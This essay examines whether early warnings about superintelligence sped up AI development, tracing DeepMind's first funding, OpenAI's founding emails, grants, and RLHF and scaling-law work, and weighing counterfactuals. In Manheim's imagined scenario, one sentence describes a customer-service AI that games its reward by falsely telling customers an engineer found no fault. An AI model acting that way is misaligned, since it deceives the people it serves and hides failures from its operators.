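Some people who take the danger of AI very seriously have come to doubt that spreading concern about it helps. Nearly all researchers and advocates assume that it does, though they disagree about how to do it. The doubters argue that early writing about superintelligence persuaded a few ambitious readers that it could be built, and that whoever built it first would shape the future. They say those readers then founded or funded the companies now racing to build it. On this account, the warnings were what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, and the evidence includes one of his own books.

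The charge that early warnings sped up AI development is more serious than the complaint that *AI 2027* encouraged a race with China, because it suggests that the leading companies might not exist without those warnings. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (2026), the blogger henryaj points out that many effective altruists expected AI to matter enormously when most people found the idea fanciful, and that several of them went on to make it more powerful. But henryaj admits that nobody knows whether all this would have happened anyway.

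### DeepMind's first investor

The earliest link is through Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom TIME describes as one of the founders of AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what their creators want. By 2010 he had been writing about superintelligence for about a decade. That year Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg were looking for money to start DeepMind, and few investors took general AI seriously. *Book Review*, a blog post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, recounts how Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a conference for believers in the singularity, and introduced him to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky then introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first backer.

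Mallaby interviewed Thiel and writes that Yudkowsky's endorsement meant a lot to him, because he had known Yudkowsky for years and Yudkowsky had never recommended a company before. Thiel was recalling this long after the event, when everyone involved knew how important DeepMind had become. Alton's *The end is nigh* also mentions the introduction, but the writers who repeat this story may all be relying on the same one or two witnesses.

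The introduction seems well established, but its effect is less certain. Thiel co-hosted the event, so two founders with a plan for general AI might well have met him without Yudkowsky's help. Thiel's colleague Luke Nosek became the main force behind the investment. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's history, Thiel was comfortable investing partly because the idea was so unfashionable, but he had stopped by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. DeepMind's founders ran short of money and sold the company to Google in 2014.

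Yudkowsky helped DeepMind through an introduction rather than an essay, but he could make that introduction because his writing had attracted a community that included Thiel, a donor, and Legg, an early commenter on his forum, LessWrong. Dafoe's field-building model would predict this kind of influence, though not that it would help an AI company.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote at the time

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that an AI far more capable than people might be impossible to control, and it became a bestseller. Elon Musk and Sam Altman both read and recommended it, and both met Bostrom in 2015. That December they launched OpenAI with Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others.

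There is evidence for this link in emails that OpenAI's founders wrote at the time. Musk's later lawsuit against Altman made many of them public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If somebody was going to build it anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". The letter that Einstein signed in 1939 similarly treated fear of a rival's project as a reason to start one.

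Altman's email is probably the best evidence for the charge. He began by asking whether AI could be prevented, which most people planning a technology company don't ask about their technology, so he had evidently taken the warnings seriously. He accepted that AI was dangerous but rejected the conclusion that nobody should build it, because he thought someone would. One critic, a researcher who joined DeepMind in 2018, calls this pattern "jumping down the slippery slope", in which people judge an outcome inevitable, decide that their own contribution hardly matters, and become a major cause of it.

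The emails also show how much OpenAI's founders feared DeepMind. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if the company won, because of its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Brockman and Sutskever saying Musk worried that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". So if Yudkowsky's introduction was essential to DeepMind, it helped create the company OpenAI's founders wanted to beat.

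The plans included safety from the beginning. In June 2015 Altman wrote that it should be "a first-class requirement". In November he proposed bylaws that would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. These provisions are unusual for a start-up, and the founders had read the book before they proposed them. By the standard used earlier for tracing documents, this is strong evidence that writing about AI risk shaped OpenAI's plans, though the founders might still have started a company without it. None of the 2015 emails in the collection mentions Bostrom or Yudkowsky. The parties to a lawsuit also influenced which emails became public, although OpenAI has published some itself.

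One exchange shows the founders responding to a specific warning. Six days after OpenAI launched, Scott Alexander published an essay arguing that sharing AI research openly could be dangerous. On 2 January 2016 a correspondent whose name is blacked out, apparently Hassabis, sent Musk a link to it. Sutskever replied to Musk that morning. He summarised the worry that if AI suddenly improved very fast, openness would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe version. He agreed that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI. But Altman had written the previous June that they would keep discussing what to make public, so the essay may only have strengthened a view they already held.

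### What people remembered later

In 2023 Altman said that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate general AI. He called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision to start OpenAI", according to DT Next, and suggested that he might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize. Critics of the warnings quote this remark more than any of the emails because it sounds like an admission from the person best placed to know.

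Altman's remark crediting Yudkowsky deserves less weight than people who cite it give it. He made it about eight years after the decision to start OpenAI, when Yudkowsky was warning the public that companies like OpenAI would probably kill everyone. The remark teased Yudkowsky and implied that OpenAI had grown out of concern for safety. The emails are consistent with it, since Altman was clearly thinking about the danger, but the reason stated in them for acting was Google.

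People's recollections also support the other side. Musk has said that as a student, more than twenty years before Bostrom's book, he listed AI among the five things most likely to affect humanity's future. If that is accurate, he might have invested in AI without reading about its dangers, though perhaps with less concern for safety. But he said this after becoming famous for companies working on several of the other items on the list, which may have shaped his memory of it.

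### Money and methods

The clearest financial link came after OpenAI was founded. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation Open Philanthropy, had dismissed the arguments of Yudkowsky's institute when he heard them in 2007, partly because few prominent experts endorsed them. He changed his mind after several prominent people praised *Superintelligence*. In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky got a seat on its board. OpenAI says its non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. If the total was about $135 million, the foundation provided 22% of it. OpenAI might have found that money elsewhere, since Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Until then, though, the grant was a large part of the budget.

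People who joined OpenAI to work on safety also helped make its models more capable. henryaj gives two examples. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. They meant it as a safety technique, but it also turned a program that continued text into an assistant that people would pay for. Amodei and several future founders of Anthropic then worked out *scaling laws*, which predict how much a model improves with more data, computing power and parameters. Investors could be more confident about spending hundreds of millions of dollars on one model because they knew roughly what they would get.

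The journalist Karen Hao describes how Amodei pushed to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 processors of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when a few dozen counted as large. Many colleagues doubted that it would work, and some wanted to grow the models more gradually. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but delay releasing the result to leave time to make it safe. He had told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model capable of a meaningful conversation about human values, so safety was part of his reasoning at the time rather than a later excuse.

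Competitors were slow to follow. DeepMind underestimated the scaling laws around 2019 and fell behind for a while. When GPT-3 came out in 2020, Google's head of research proposed pooling the company's computing power to train one giant model, but its leaders didn't agree until ChatGPT alarmed them more than two years later. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such an expensive technology without saying exactly what it would be good for.

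This is the strongest evidence that the acceleration amounted to years rather than months. But Amodei worked with Alec Radford, who built the first GPT, and Sutskever, who directed the scaling work, and neither had come to OpenAI from the safety movement. Google, which had invented the transformer design that all these models use, was also training its own large language models.

### Would it have happened anyway?

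Defenders of the early writers reply that other people would have built the same thing. Hassabis, Sutskever, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun would all have worked on AI if LessWrong had never existed. Gamers would still have paid for faster graphics processors. As the processors became cheaper, more people could afford to try to train a very large model, and eventually one of them would have persuaded an investor. Barnett and colleagues estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 only about two years after the necessary computing power became available, so OpenAI's enthusiasm can have sped up development only by however much longer a less eager company would have taken.

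The second defence is that the same writing led nearly everyone who works on AI safety into the field. One long-standing LessWrong user thinks that without it, people would have put about a hundredth of the effort into AI safety. OpenAI treated safety as part of its purpose from its founding, and so does Anthropic, which safety-minded researchers founded after leaving OpenAI. Another commenter had expected general AI to come from a financial firm or a company with no interest in the danger, and thinks the companies actually in the lead are clearly better.

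These two defences are hard to combine. If rival laboratories would have formed without the early warnings, other warnings would probably have appeared too, because the danger becomes easier to see as the systems improve. Hinton and other prominent scientists might have become worried on their own. A defender therefore can't treat all of the acceleration as inevitable and all of the safety work as a product of the warnings. Critics are also inconsistent if they blame the warnings for every laboratory but assume that a safety movement would have formed anyway.

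Some critics reject the question of what would have happened otherwise. The researcher who joined DeepMind in 2018 argues that if two groups are each about to do something harmful, both are responsible, even if either would have done it without the other. That may be right about blame, but if someone else would have replaced a founder the next day, the founder had almost no influence on what happened.

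### Manheim's quiet world

David Manheim, who writes about AI risk, imagines in detail a world without the early warnings. In his story, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman. Hinton never worries about AI, and nobody outside science fiction takes general AI seriously. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist.

Progress starts later. Researchers at Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories still develop transformers, because they are useful for translation. Cloud companies sell language models to businesses as a dull product with few safeguards, and see little reason to pay for training on human preferences. The public notices the models only in 2025, when they take over a good deal of office work. When the models fail, companies only patch them. One telephone company rewards its system for closing complaints quickly, and the system learns to tell customers that an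 engineer has already visited and found no fault.

Then somebody notices that bigger models work much better. The chips of 2027 are far more powerful than those OpenAI had in 2020, so companies can develop several generations of models quickly. By the end of the story, this world has almost caught up with the timeline of *AI 2027*, but hardly anyone has studied how to control the systems that now run its infrastructure.

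Manheim says that this is a story, not evidence. He offers it in response to what he sees as an equally fictitious story, in which a world without the early warnings simply gets more time to make AI safe. It is an effective reply to that assumption because it shows how a late start could lead to faster and less careful development later.

The story is less convincing as a forecast, because several of its details favour his conclusion. In his story, the Dutch company ASML licenses the technology for making the most advanced chips to several other firms during the pandemic, which removes a bottleneck just before AI needs the chips. He also removes every prominent person who worried about AI, but the claim that warnings sped up AI development is about a few books, essays and introductions. Removing only *Superintelligence* would leave a world much more like ours.

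### What a net judgement needs

Anyone who wants to know whether the warnings did more good than harm needs at least three quantities: the number of years by which they brought advanced AI forward (*T*), the reduction in risk that each of those years would otherwise have allowed (*v*), and the reduction from safety work that wouldn't exist without the warnings (*S*). If we measure risk as the percentage chance of a catastrophe, the net change is

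*Tv* − *S*.

A positive result means the warnings raised the risk. The inputs below are invented, but people who know the subject hold views similar to each of them.

| Years of acceleration (*T*) | Risk each extra year would have removed (*v*) | Risk removed by additional safety work (*S*) | Net change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 point | 3 points | 2 points lower |
| 5 | 1 point | 3 points | 2 points higher |
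| 5 | 1 point | 10 points | 5 points lower |
| 5 | 3 points | 10 points | 5 points higher |
| 4 | −0.5 points | 3 points | 5 points lower |

The last row represents a world like Manheim's, where each year of delay increases the risk because cheap chips accumulate and make the eventual jump more sudden. In that case the acceleration itself reduced the risk. Someone who also values getting AI's medicines and wealth sooner would count them as a separate benefit of the warnings.

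Published guesses about *T* vary widely. In a 2023 LessWrong discussion, one participant put the acceleration at about five years, while another had thought that people had 10 to 40 years in mind. A third gave a 3% chance that it was more than a decade. A fourth argued that even if the warnings had started serious work on general AI ten years early, they would have brought its arrival forward by less than four years, because people who started later would have better hardware and could move faster. A long critique of Anthropic's founders includes a guess that OpenAI shortened the wait for something like ChatGPT by at least a few years. That is a different quantity from *T*, because a product can arrive years early without bringing the last stage forward by as much.

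None of these people published a calculation. The hardware argument makes the higher figures hard to believe, as Google's slow reaction does for a figure near zero. A range of one to five years seems reasonable, though it is little better than a guess.

The other two quantities are even less certain, and they depend on each other. A year of delay reduces risk mainly if people use it to work on safety, and without the warnings, far fewer people would have been doing that. Critics therefore overestimate *v* when they value each lost year by what today's safety researchers could do with it. For example, if an extra year reduces risk by 2 points with the present field and by 0.5 points with a tenth of the people, losing five years raises risk by 2.5 points rather than 10.

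Several writers nevertheless think the acceleration outweighed the benefit. The critic of Anthropic's founders sees no safety breakthrough in their work big enough to justify the speed-up, and thinks companies would have made their products superficially polite anyway to satisfy customers and regulators. The researcher who joined DeepMind in 2018 observes that the field set out to advance safety faster than capabilities and mostly did the reverse. He cares even more about the field's honesty, because he doubts people who gained power from this failure will use it well. Even if the plan failed by its own standard, though, the world might not have been safer without it. A participant in the 2023 discussion said he wouldn't trade everything LessWrong had produced, including its explanation of the alignment problem, for five more years.

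Early warnings about AI helped recruit some of the people who built the leading AI companies, and probably sped up the development of powerful AI. Whether they made a catastrophe more likely depends on things nobody can measure yet, including how much the safety work eventually achieves.

Even if the charge is entirely correct, it applies less to writers today. In 2010, one author's endorsement could help a general-AI company get funded because almost nobody else believed in the idea. Every large technology company now believes in it, so another essay saying that superintelligence is possible gives them no new reason to build it. But an essay could still do harm if it explained a cheaper way to build superintelligence or persuaded another government that it must build it first.
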